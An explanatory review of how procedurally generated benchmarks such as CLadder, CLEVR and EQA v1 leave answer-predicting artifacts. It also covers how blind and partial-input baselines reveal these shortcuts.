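# Exploitable artifacts in procedurally generated benchmarks

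## How a benchmark generator leaves patterns a model can exploit

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. People write some benchmarks by hand or collect the items from exams and websites. Other benchmarks come from a procedural generator, a program that produces items and their answers from templates, rules and random sampling. A template is a fixed pattern with slots, such as "What color is the [object]?". The generator fills the slots to make an instance, such as "What color is the sphere?", and stores it with the correct answer, called the label.

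A generator's sampling rules determine how often each answer occurs, which wrong options appear with the right one, and which objects appear in which questions. An artifact is a pattern produced by this process that predicts the answer. A shortcut is a way of answering that uses an artifact instead of the skill being tested. For example, if the answer to most counting questions in a test is "two", a model that can't count can still get most of them right by always answering "two".

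### Why researchers generate tests

Benchmarks are usually generated procedurally to avoid contamination. Language models train on a large share of the public web, which may include the questions and answers of an older benchmark, so a high score may reflect recall. A generator can produce a new test for every evaluation. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph problems and games, and claimed that the approach "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents analyse the weights of neural networks, rebuilds its networks from fresh random seeds and shuffles their internal dimensions, so an agent gains nothing from remembering where a flaw was in an earlier release.

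Generation also makes grading exact. The program holds a full description of each item, so it can compute the answer without a human annotator. *ReSyn* (2026), a system that generates training tasks, lists as an advantage that one program can check many instances. Where a puzzle has several solutions, *BeyondBench* (2025) enumerates them all and accepts any of them. The designer can also raise the difficulty by changing a number. *WeightBench* scales each task by the formula v(L) = v₀ × g^L, where L is the level. For example, an agent that must trace a network's logic through 3 hidden layers at level 1 faces 9 at level 2, with a current cap of 24.

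### Recalling items and learning the generator

A fresh seed generates new items from the same distribution, because the templates, slot values and sampling rules stay the same. Recall helps only with items that appeared in training, but a model that has learned regularities in the generator's output also does well on new items. The usual check for leaks compares scores on a published seed with scores on a private one. This check detects only recall, because a learned regularity raises both scores equally.

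*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) documents such patterns in CLadder, a widely used 2023 generator of yes/no questions about cause and effect. A CLadder question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks, for instance, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. The team generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on surface features of the text. The forest averaged 87% accuracy on questions outside its training folds, roughly the level of current language models, and reached 100% on one question type, collider bias.

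Many questions about an average treatment effect give the probability of X without Y (p₁) and with Y (p₂), then ask whether bringing about Y will increase or decrease the chance of X. A model can answer nearly all of them by comparing p₁ with p₂ and checking whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease". This comparison is correct when nothing else influences both X and Y. But some of the questions give as many as seven probabilities, and the first two are still enough, which means the generator seldom samples numbers for which the others would reverse the answer. A model can therefore skip the adjustment that the question was meant to test.

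Language models pick up such patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models that had probably never been exposed to CLadder data. The models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before training, but all four passed 80% after 2,000 labelled examples and 94% after 16,000. The team argue that the models were not learning causal reasoning, because one with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion, which they would not expect if the models were acquiring a hard skill. The random forest seems to me stronger evidence, since it got most of the way to these scores without anything resembling causal inference.

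Models can also exploit such patterns in picture and video benchmarks. VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning about filmed scenes. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this distributional contamination, where new items follow an old template. They point out that keeping the test set private does not protect against it. One remedy they list is regenerating items from a published generator, but the CLadder results are evidence against this. Regenerated items carry the same pattern as the originals, so a model that relies on it scores the same on both. Their other remedy, changing items while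 keeping the required skill the same, works only if the change also breaks the pattern.

### Where artifacts enter

The most obvious artifacts are uneven answer frequencies. Brown and colleagues found that over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". A generator that draws its questions from ordinary scenes can produce this skew unintentionally, because small counts are more common than large ones in such scenes.

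Multiple-choice items also need a procedure for generating distractors, the wrong options. The blogger shash42 notes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that the correct option can then stand out as the odd one among artificial distractors. This can happen with GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 generated training items. Its creators cut a passage out of a real document and had a language model write the distractors, so only the correct option is original text. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, inspected ten of the set's programming items by hand and found that each distractor was instead the correct code with one token changed, such as "<" to ">". This removes the difference in style but creates another pattern. Two distractors with different changes differ from each other in two places and from the correct code in only one, so the option closest to all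 the others is likely to be right, and a model can find it without reading the question.

A less visible source is the order of sampling. Some generators fix the content first and compute the label from it, as *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) does for questions about rendered scenes. Unless the generator corrects for this, the answer frequencies depend on how likely each kind of object is to appear. If a scene has ten objects in eight equally likely colours, the answer to "Is there a red object?" is "yes" in 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%, of scenes. Specifying one of three shapes, two sizes and two materials as well makes 96 equally likely kinds of object. The answer to "Is there a large red metal sphere?" is then "yes" in only 1 − (95/96)¹⁰, or about 10%, of scenes, so the number of adjectives in a question predicts its answer.

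A generator can instead choose the label first, by a coin toss, and then build a scene to match. The answers split evenly, but different code builds the "yes" and "no" scenes. Suppose the program makes a "yes" scene by adding the requested object to a random scene and leaves "no" scenes as they are. Then "yes" scenes contain one more object on average, and a model can beat chance by counting objects without reading the question.

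The remaining source of exploitable patterns is repetition across splits. Designers usually divide a benchmark into a training set and a test set, and a generator with few templates and few slot values soon produces the same item for both. Johnson and colleagues counted only 244 distinct questions among the 15,616 in SHAPES, a visual data set older than CLEVR. In CLEVR itself, 17,335 of the 149,988 test questions also occur in the training set. A repeated question may have a different answer when the image is new, but if its wording usually goes with one answer, a model can learn that answer from the training set. In a text-only benchmark, the answer repeats along with the question.

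### Partial-input baselines and what to compare them with

Researchers measure how far such patterns go by withholding part of each item. They test whether a partial-input baseline, a model that receives too little of the item to solve it properly, still beats chance. For questions about images, this baseline is a blind model, which never receives the image. Johnson and colleagues ran blind models on CLEVR in 2016. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues applied the same idea to natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) recount in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that the aim was to set a tougher standard than always giving the most common answer. On SNLI, a data set created by crowd workers, a model that read only the second sentence scored 35 points higher than one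 that always gave the most common answer.

"Better than chance" can mean several things, and the choice matters. Consider a test of 1,000 yes/no questions about images, made from two templates.

| Template | Items | "Yes" | "No" | Best fixed answer | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 480 (80%) | 120 | "yes" | 480 |
| B | 400 | 120 (30%) | 280 | "no" | 280 |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 400 | "yes" | 600 |

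Random guessing scores 50%, and always answering "yes" scores 60%. Answering "yes" to template A and "no" to template B gets 480 + 280 = 760 of 1,000 items right, or 76%, using only the wording of the questions. A model that has access to the images and scores 78% is therefore 28 points above chance but only 2 points above this rule.

If template t makes up a share w(t) of the test and P(a | t) is the frequency of answer a within it, the rule of giving each template's most common answer scores Σ w(t) × max P(a | t), with the maximum taken over the answers. This is never lower than the score from always giving the test's most common answer, and the two are equal only when one answer is the most common, or ties for it, in every template. Balancing the answers across the whole test does not prevent the rule from scoring well. If one template has 500 items with 90% "yes" answers and another has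 500 with 10%, half of all answers are "yes", but the rule scores 90%. An imbalance that appears only once the question is known is called question-conditional bias.

A trained blind model can score higher than the per-template rule because it can also use slot values and combinations of words. If it scored 85% on the test above, 9 of those points would come from patterns finer than the template. The rule's most common answers should come from separate training items, because counting them on the test items inflates its score. In a group of only two items, each equally likely to be yes or no, picking the majority after looking at the labels scores 75% on average, and the 25 points above chance are luck.

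### An artifact in the data and a model that uses it

A high partial-input score shows that a data set contains a shortcut, but a model given the full item may not take it. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by selecting items that simple models could solve from part of the wording, then editing the withheld part by hand so that the correct answer changed but the wording that had pointed to the original answer stayed. A model trained on the flawed data still got more than 70% of most kinds of edited item right, though only 42% where "neutral" had become "entailment", which suggests it had learned to use the context much of the time. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a data set with a low partial-input score can still contain exploitable patterns, because some appear only when both parts of an item are present.

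Xin reports a case in which a model did not exploit an artifact. A classifier that measured only surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, could tell GooseReason's real options from its machine-written ones slightly better than chance (0.562, where chance is 0.5). Xin then trained one model on the original items and another on paraphrased items without the difference in style, and tested both with distractors in the original style. The first lost 2.1 points of accuracy and the second 2.7, so training on the artifact had not made the model more susceptible to those distractors. The evidence is weak because each model was trained only once, for 60 steps, and reached just 28% to 30% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. The models had probably learned too little to pick up the shortcut.

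The evidence that models use such patterns in CLadder comes from deleting parts of the questions. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, five leading language models lost between 0.6 and 4.2 points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above 50%. Some of that margin may come from everyday knowledge about the variables, or from guesses that happen to match an uneven answer distribution. A fairer baseline than 50% would be the score from always giving the most common answer for each question type. Still, the models plainly get many answers right without doing the calculation.

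It remains unclear how the language models reach their CLadder scores. When the same team tested them on CounterBench, a similar benchmark, their scores fell to between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. So the language models probably don't rely on the features that make CLadder easy for the forest, and the forest's 87% on CLadder cannot by itself explain their scores.

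shash42 argues that an artifact can become harmful even if no current model exploits it, because developers tune later models to score higher on a successful benchmark, and exploiting the artifact is often the easiest way to do so. A comparison between two such models may then favour the one that relies more on the artifact over the one with more of the skill.

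## CLEVR and balancing before release

A designer can try to remove such patterns before releasing a benchmark. Johnson and colleagues did this with CLEVR, a set of 100,000 computer-drawn images and almost a million generated questions about them. They named it after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. They wanted a test that a model couldn't pass by relying on similar cues.

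### How the generator builds a question

The program first chooses three to ten objects, giving each a random shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (small or large), material (rubber or metal), colour (one of eight) and position. It stores them as a scene graph, which lists each object's attributes and records which other objects are to its left, to its right, behind it or in front of it. No two objects may intersect, each must be at least partly visible, and small gaps must separate them so that "left of" is never ambiguous. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the scene with small random shifts of the camera and lights.

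Next, the program chooses one of 90 question families. A family combines a program template, which specifies the reasoning steps, with about four text templates that express those steps in English. For instance, "How many [colour] [material] things are there?" becomes "How many red things are there?" if the material slot stays empty. The matching program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Some families have up to 19 slots.

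The number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of slots, so trying every combination would take too long. The generator uses a depth-first search, filling one slot at a time and abandoning a partial question as soon as the scene rules it out. If a scene has no spheres, for example, the search drops every question about something to the right of the sphere without trying the remaining slots. Once all the slots are full, the generator runs the question's program on the scene graph to get the answer.

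### Ill-posed and degenerate questions

Many of the remaining questions would still make bad test items. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" If several cubes are to the right of the sphere, the question is ill-posed, because it has no single answer. If the scene has only one cube, the question is degenerate, because the reference to the sphere is unnecessary.

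A degenerate question lets a model skip the spatial reasoning the question is meant to test. If a scene contains only one cube, a model can report the colour of the cube "to the right of" another object without knowing what that phrase means. Testing a blind model can't reveal this shortcut, because using it requires the image, so the generator has to check each question against its scene.

The GitHub user jcjohnson, apparently CLEVR's first author, posted a question-generation script that shows how such checks can work, but didn't state whether this version produced the released data. The script intentionally allows about 10% of the available spatial relations to change nothing. The script includes no explanation for this, but one possible reason is that a strict ban would create another pattern. If the relation always mattered, the example question would reveal that the scene contains a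 second cube elsewhere.

### Balancing answers within a family

The last step is rejection sampling, which discards some generated candidates so that the rest follow a chosen distribution. Johnson and colleagues aimed for a roughly uniform distribution of answers within each question family. Questions in a family share their linguistic structure, so this limits question-conditional bias.

The CLEVR script balances answers by keeping running counts for each question family. It skips a candidate question if its answer's count is more than 1.1 times that of the second most common answer, or more than five times the median count, with medians below 5 treated as 5. All counts reset to zero every 250 scenes.

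This keeps the split close to even for yes/no questions, but the rule is much looser for counting questions, which have eleven possible answers (0 to 10). With ten questions per scene and 90 families, each family gets about 28 questions between resets, so the median rule, which starts to apply only once an answer passes 25 uses, will rarely take effect. The other rule limits only the most common answer, so two equally common answers could together account for nearly all of a family's questions.

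### What a blind model can still predict

Johnson and colleagues tested the result with two blind baselines. One always gives the most common training answer for the question's type, such as counting or colour. The other is an LSTM, a neural network that reads the question word by word. The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of human crowd workers and the best model in the 2016 paper, which uses attention to focus on parts of the image.

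| Question type | Most common answer | Blind LSTM | Attention model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 50 | 50 | 87 | 97 |
| Colour | 12 | 13 | 81 | 95 |
| Material | 49 | 51 | 88 | 94 |
| Shape | 33 | 33 | 85 | 94 |
| Existence | 50 | 61 | 71 | 97 |
| Counting | 35 | 42 | 52 | 87 |
| Equal numbers | 51 | 63 | 60 | 79 |
| Fewer | 52 | 73 | 82 | 87 |
| More | 50 | 71 | 74 | 91 |

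On the first four types, the blind scores are close to chance: 50% for two sizes, 12.5% for eight colours, 50% for two materials and 33.3% for three shapes. Rejection sampling probably contributes little to this. The generator draws each object's attributes independently, so the words "large cube" carry almost no information about the cube's colour, and the answers would be nearly even without balancing.

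Questions that compare attributes are a better test of balancing. Two random objects have the same colour one time in eight, so without balancing, a model that always answered "no" to "Are they the same colour?" would score about 87.5%. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) reran the baselines in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* and reported 52.5% for both blind models on these questions, so the balancing clearly worked here.

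It worked less well for existence, counting and number comparison. On existence questions, the LSTM scored 61% although "yes" and "no" were equally common. Johnson and colleagues suspected that, as in the earlier sphere example, longer descriptions more often go with "no". The script contains a mechanism that would produce this. To get enough "no" answers, it adds random descriptions to those that fit something in the scene. In a scene of six random objects, the fitting descriptions specify about 2.3 attributes on average and the random ones about 3.0. (These averages are a calculation from the code, not published figures.)

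On questions about equal numbers, no model with access to the image beat the blind LSTM. On counting, the attention model's 52% was 43 points above the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven answers, but only 10 points above the LSTM's 42%.

### Why balancing a family need not balance its members

A question family can have perfectly balanced answers overall even if the answers to its individual questions are unbalanced. An example, derived here rather than taken from the CLEVR paper, uses scenes of six random objects and a counting family with only two questions, "How many red things are there?" and "How many large things are there?" Each object has a 1/8 chance of being red and a 1/2 chance of being large, so a scene has on average 6 × 1/8 = 0.75 red objects and 6 × 1/2 = 3 large ones.

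Suppose the generator produces 350 questions of each kind. The first two rows of the table show how many have each answer, rounded to whole numbers. In the last two rows, the generator instead produces a much larger pool and keeps 100 questions for each answer.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red", unbalanced | 157 | 135 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "large", unbalanced | 5 | 33 | 82 | 109 | 82 | 33 | 5 |
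| "red", balanced | 97 | 80 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "large", balanced | 3 | 20 | 63 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Before balancing, the best fixed answer ("1") is right 24% of the time. A blind model that answers "0" to questions containing "red" and "3" to those containing "large" is right 38% of the time. After balancing, every fixed answer is right 14% of the time, but a blind model that answers "0" for "red" and "6" for "large" is right 28% of the time, still about 14 points higher.

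The reason is that the sampler keeps or rejects a question based only on its answer. If P(w, a) is the share of candidates with wording w and answer a, and r(a) is the chance of keeping answer a, the kept questions are distributed in proportion to P(w, a) × r(a). Since r(a) is the same for every question with answer a, the mix of wordings within each answer doesn't change. With K equally common answers, the best blind rule based on wording has an accuracy of (1/K) × Σ max P(w | a), where the sum runs over the wordings and the maximum over the answers. This equals 1/K only if every answer has the same mix of wordings. The colour comparisons above nearly meet this condition, because two objects match in colour one time in eight however the question describes them.

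Number comparisons can be even more predictable. In scenes of six random objects, large objects outnumber red ones 88% of the time, and the reverse is true 3% of the time. The answer to "Are there fewer red things than large things?" is therefore usually "yes", and if the two groups are swapped, it is nearly always "no". A question family with equal numbers of both versions would have 46% "yes" answers and look almost balanced, but a model that never sees the image could get 93% right.

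The published results fit this account. A model that averages the question's word vectors, and so loses their order, scored near chance on "fewer" and "more" questions even with the image, while the blind LSTM passed 70%, as expected if the useful clue is which group comes first. The evidence for counting is less clear. The LSTM beat the most common answer by 7 points, which is in the expected direction, but that baseline pools all counting families, so some of the lead may come from differences between families. A baseline that used each family's most common answer would account for those differences.

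Balancing every wording separately would fix the problem in principle, but some of the required scenes hardly ever occur. For six to be as common an answer as zero when a question counts red objects, the generator would need scenes with six red objects, and only 1 in 262,144 random six-object scenes is all red. Johnson and colleagues faced a version of this difficulty and made their sampler favour a uniform distribution of counting answers without enforcing one. GQA, a later data set of questions about real photographs, smooths its answer frequencies without making them equal.

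### Shortcuts that need the image

No blind test can detect certain other shortcuts in CLEVR. Johnson and colleagues found that many long questions could be shortened without changing the answer for the particular image. In an example from the paper's supplement, a scene contains two cubes and a cylinder, and the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The question is not degenerate, because the cylinder is needed to identify the cube. But both cubes are brown, so a model that ignores the cylinder still answers correctly.

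To measure this, the team removed steps from each question's program to find the shortest version that still gave the right answer on that image. On questions that asked for an attribute, models did worse as this effective length grew, but their accuracy had no clear relation to the full program's length. A benchmark that graded difficulty by the number of steps in the full program would have overstated how much reasoning these models could do.

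Spatial questions had a similar weakness. A model can often find "the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the picture. Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by replacing each relation with the corresponding half of the image and checking whether the answer stayed the same. On questions whose answer changed, no model beat the blind LSTM at counting, and none beat always giving the most common answer on existence. The models' scores on spatial questions were therefore weak evidence of whether they understood spatial relations.

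In *CLEVR-Ref+*, Liu et al. (2019) found another problem when they adapted the generator to a task in which a model must locate the objects that a phrase describes. They describe CLEVR's procedure as flipping a fair coin for each of the four attributes to decide whether to mention it. The resulting descriptions usually fit very few objects, so a model could often find the target from the target's own attributes and ignore the rest of the phrase. To fix this, they counted how many objects each possible description would match, picked one of those numbers at random, and then picked a description that matched that many objects. This balances how many candidates a model has to choose between, which balancing the final answers would not do.

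### Swapping colours between training and test

Because the generator controls every attribute, Johnson and colleagues could also plant a link between shape and colour in the training data and reverse it in one test set. They called this the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT). In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can have any colour in both. The team trained models on A and tested them on both conditions.

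When asked for the colour of a cube or cylinder, the blind LSTM scored 20.2% in Condition A, above the 12.5% chance level, because the planted pattern let it use the shape word to narrow the options to four colours. In Condition B, it fell to 7.4%, below chance, because it was guessing from the wrong four. The attention model, which could see the colours, fell from 85% to 51% on the same questions, so it must have relied partly on shape. On spheres, its accuracy stayed at about 84%.

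A drawback of the test is that its training data contain more artifacts than ordinary CLEVR. In the 2017 experiments by Johnson and colleagues, the blind LSTM scored 55.2% overall in Condition A and 47.0% on the main data set. Colour questions are only part of the reason. For example, a red object in Condition A can't be a cube, so the answer to "Is there a red cube?" is always "no".

The team's new model, which translates each question into a program and runs it with small neural networks, scored 96.6% on Condition A and 73.7% on Condition B. The team points out that a model that never sees a red cube does not need to learn that "red" refers to colour and not shape. The drop therefore shows that the model learned a different meaning from the intended one, which the training images did little to rule out. After further training on 30,000 questions from B, the model reached 92.7% there but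 fell to 76.1% on A.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, describes CoGenT as a controlled test of systematic generalisation. But CoGenT tests only for the pattern its designers chose. A model that passes may still use description length to guess whether an object exists, because Condition B leaves that clue in place.

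### Later scores and the authors' warning

Models soon outscored people on the main data set. The 2017 program-based model reached 96.9% overall, compared with 92.6% for crowd workers. In *DDRprog*, Suarez, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2018) reported 98.3% for their own model and 97.6% for FiLM, a network trained without the programs. They considered CLEVR "effectively solved". Clues in the wording can't explain these results, since the blind LSTM scores only 47.0%.

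A model can use the image and still depend heavily on the generator's regularities. One version of the program-based model was trained on only 18,000 of CLEVR's programs, at most 4% of the distinct ones, and still scored 95.4%. Johnson and colleagues also asked crowd workers to write their own questions about CLEVR images, with the same set of possible answers. The same version scored 54.0% on these questions, and 66.6% after further training on human questions. Part of the drop comes from new words and from questions that need skills CLEVR doesn't teach, so not all of it is evidence of shortcuts.

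The team saw a similar drop without changing the style of the language. They trained the model only on families with short programs, and it scored 95.9% on those families but 55.3% on families with long programs. A blind LSTM with the same training scored 48.6% on the long questions. The program-based model often found the right objects but produced programs that were too short. CLOSURE, a later test, checks for this kind of failure on new combinations of familiar CLEVR phrases.

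The original CLEVR paper warned that accuracy on the data set was not a goal in itself. It said that a hand-built system that knew the rules of CLEVR's scenes might do well and would still fail on real ones, so researchers should use CLEVR together with other data sets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) repeats the advice and adds that models can overfit to CLEVR's few kinds of object. Researchers still use CLEVR this way. *NePTune* (2025), a system that combines a language model with an object detector, includes it as one of several tests of visual reasoning.

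## Embodied Question Answering and question-only models

In CLEVR, a model gets the whole scene in one image. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) drew on CLEVR's generator for a harder task, in which an agent must find an object before it can answer a question about it. The agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has no map and sees only through its own camera. It moves forward or turns until it decides to stop, then picks an answer from a fixed list of colours, rooms and objects.

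The houses come from SUNCG, a collection of about 45,000 3D interiors that people designed with an online tool. The first version of the data set, EQA v1, uses about 750 of them and four templates:

- "What room is the [object] located in?"
- "What color is the [object]?"
- "What color is the [object] in the [room]?"
- "What is [on/above/below/next to] the [object] in the [room]?"

As in CLEVR, each template has a program that computes the answer from a stored description of the scene. For a location question, the program lists the objects in the house, keeps those that occur exactly once, and looks up the room each one is in. If a house has two air conditioners, no location question is generated about "the air conditioner".

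### The entropy filter

Realistic houses contain patterns that CLEVR's random scenes don't. Refrigerators are almost always in kitchens, so an agent could memorise that answer and never look for the refrigerator. To remove such questions, Das and colleagues took each filled-in question, computed its answer in every house it applied to, and measured how evenly the answers were spread. Their measure was normalized entropy, usually defined as

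H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log K,

where p(a) is the share of houses with answer a and K is the number of different answers. H is 0 if every house has the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. The team dropped questions with a value below 0.5. They also dropped questions that applied to fewer than four houses, because entropy estimates from so few cases are unreliable.

This filter checks each question separately, whereas CLEVR's sampler balanced answers only within a family of questions. But it doesn't balance the answers to the questions it keeps, and its limit of 0.5 is loose. If a question applies to nine houses and eight of them share an answer, H is 0.503 and the question stays. It also stays if one of five answers is right half the time and the other four split the rest evenly, which gives an H of 0.86.

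Das and colleagues compared several ways of navigating, but didn't test a model that answered from the question alone. They scored agents by the average rank of the correct answer among their guesses. One agent ignored the question when choosing where to go. When it started ten actions from the object, it finished 1.44 metres farther from it, and the correct answer had an average rank of 3.18. When the team led the agent along the shortest path to the object, the average rank was 3.21. They suggested that the shortest path may not end with the best view. Another explanation is that the answers depended mostly on the question, which a question-only test might have shown.

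### The blindfold study

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, ran the missing question-only test on an expanded release of EQA v1, which has 8,985 questions (7,190 for training, 862 for validation and 933 for testing). One of their blind models was a bag-of-words classifier, which averages the vectors for a question's words and predicts an answer from the average. Another, a nearest-neighbour lookup, finds the same question in the training set, or the one that shares the most words with it, and gives that question's most common answer. They also trained the question-reading part of the original agent, an LSTM, on its own.

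The table compares their test accuracy, in percent, with published scores for two navigating agents. Das and colleagues introduced the first, PACMAN, along with the task. The second, from *Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering* (2018), divides the task into subgoals, such as finding the living room and then the sofa, and has a separate policy for each kind of subgoal. The columns give the agent's starting distance from the object.

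| Model | 10 actions | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 17.15 | 17.15 | 17.15 |
| Question-only LSTM | 46.07 | 46.07 | 46.07 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 48.45 | 48.45 | 48.45 |
| Bag of words | 50.34 | 50.34 | 50.34 |
| PACMAN | 50.21 | 42.26 | 40.76 |
| Neural Modular Control | 53.58 | 46.21 | 44.32 |

Neural Modular Control beat the bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the question, by 3 points when the agent started ten actions from the target object. At that distance, the object is less than a metre away on average and often already in view. When the agent started 30 and 50 actions away, it scored 4 and 6 points lower than the classifier.

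Moving around could even make the answers worse. When PACMAN started 50 actions away, it scored 5 points less than its question-reading part did alone. This is likely because its answering module was trained on views from the end of the shortest path, which show the right object. When the agent navigates badly, the module gets views of something else.

### Why a lookup table does so well

The main cause is the uneven answer distributions that the entropy filter did not remove. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) found that one answer accounts for half of all answers to a typical EQA v1 question. For example, half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are grey.

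The 17.15% baseline doesn't show this because it gives the same answer to every question. A chart in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) shows 1,984 questions with the answer "brown", the most common colour, and 978 with "bedroom", the most common room. A rule that answered "brown" to every colour question and "bedroom" to every location question would be right on about 33% of the data set. The comparison is rough because the counts cover all three splits, but it suggests that about half of the lookup's lead over the most common answer comes from recognising the template, and the rest from knowing which object the question is about.

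The second cause is repetition. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also occurred in the training set. That is more than 99%, compared with about 12% for CLEVR. In the first release, the 4,246 training questions had only 147 different wordings. The designers had kept the test houses out of the training set, so this was an instance split, in which every pairing of a question with a house was new even though the question usually wasn't.

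Removing the repeated questions would prevent exact lookup, but the bag-of-words classifier could probably still learn from one question template that bathtubs are often grey and use this to answer questions from another template.

The classifier's accuracy varied by question type. In one run, it scored 53.31% on colour, 51.72% on location and 9.09% on prepositions. Anand and colleagues attribute the low preposition score to the small number of such questions, 2.44% of the training set, and to their more varied answers. The filter had already removed many preposition questions because common spatial relations were too easy to guess. The filter therefore worked fairly well on this type, but so few preposition questions remained that they hardly affect the overall score.

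### How much vision could help

To test whether the images were useful, Anand and colleagues gave two models the last five views from the shortest path to the object, so neither had to navigate. The original answering module scored 55.9%, and a version that read the question as a bag of words scored 56.5%. Even with perfect navigation, vision added only about 6 points to the best blind score.

Thomason and colleagues found a larger benefit from vision with the same kind of views. Their full model scored 64.0%, compared with 48.8% for a question-only model. Together, the two studies put the benefit of vision on EQA v1 somewhere between 6 and 15 points. Differences in training may explain the disagreement.

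A model that received only the views, without the question, still scored 44.2%. Thomason and colleagues explain that it could pick out prominent colours and features of the room. The shortest path probably makes this easier, because it usually ends with one object filling most of the picture, and that object is the one the question is about.

### Navigating without the question or the images

Thomason and colleagues also tested navigation separately. They trained versions of the EQA agent with zeros in place of the question, the images or both. Every version still received its previous action as input. The table shows each version's average distance from the object, in metres, when it stopped.

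| Inputs | 10 actions | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and images | 0.97 | 4.17 | 8.83 |
| Images only | 0.95 | 4.11 | 8.83 |
| Question only | 0.99 | 4.64 | 9.51 |
| Neither | 0.89 | 4.53 | 9.56 |

The agent did as well without the question as with it, so it was probably exploring generally rather than looking for the object in the question. When agents started ten actions away from the object, the one that received neither input stopped closest to it.

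A restricted agent can also score well compared with the full agent because the full agent was poorly trained. The team found this on Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. When the agents trained only on steps along the correct route, an agent without images reached the goal in unfamiliar homes 22.1% of the time, and the full agent 19.6%. When they instead trained by following their own choices, the full agent reached the goal 21.8% of the time, and the agents lacking either images or directions only about 14%. The benchmark did require both inputs, but the full agent learned to use them only when it could make mistakes in training.

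Blind answering was much less successful on IQUAD V1, which has generated questions about kitchens with randomly rearranged contents. The question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as giving the most common answer for each question type, while the full model scored 88.3%.

### Two replies

In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) argued that researchers should score navigation as well as answers. Under that scoring, a blind model does badly because it makes no progress towards the object. Their own agent started an average of 11 metres away in the 50-action condition and got 2.36 metres closer.

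This rules out a model that never moves, but an agent can navigate a little and still answer from the wording of the question. Wu and colleagues' agent scored 52.91%, 48.01% and 47.29% from the three distances, so it remained below the bag-of-words classifier when it started 30 or 50 actions away. They also describe a case in which PACMAN answered correctly while still far from the object. Separate averages for accuracy and distance don't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need to compare accuracy between runs where the agent saw the object and runs where it didn't.

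In *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019) changed the questions instead. Their agent has to visit two or more places and compare them, as in "Is the dresser in the bedroom bigger than the oven in the kitchen?" Every answer is "yes" or "no", and the team raised the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. With two possible answers, this means the more common one can make up at most about 68% of the total, down from about 89%. The question-only models scored between 48% and 54%, while always answering "no" scored 53.28%. The stricter filter thus removed nearly all the advantage of knowing the question, at least for the simple models they tried.

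### Blind tests in later benchmarks

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) replaced templates with more than 1,600 questions that people wrote about scans and videos of real places. Its blind baseline is a language model that receives only the question. Models with visual information often did no better than this baseline on questions about spatial relations. The language model was not trained on OpenEQA's questions, so its correct answers reflect general knowledge and lucky guesses. A similar baseline on EQA v1 could miss patterns such as the grey bathtubs, which the blindfold classifier learned from the training set.

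*Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark on which knowing the question gives no advantage. Each question appears twice, with two Minecraft environments that have different answers, and the model chooses between those two answers. A model that gives the same answer both times gets exactly one right. GPT-4o scored 50.7% without images and 82.7% with screenshots from people who had explored the environments. This 32-point gap is much larger than the 6.3-point gap between a blind and a sighted model on the part of OpenEQA that requires exploration. The benchmark has only 424 items because the team had to find two suitable environments for every question and check the answers by hand. GPT-4o also didn't have to navigate, since it was given the screenshots, so its score measures only whether it can use what the explorers saw.

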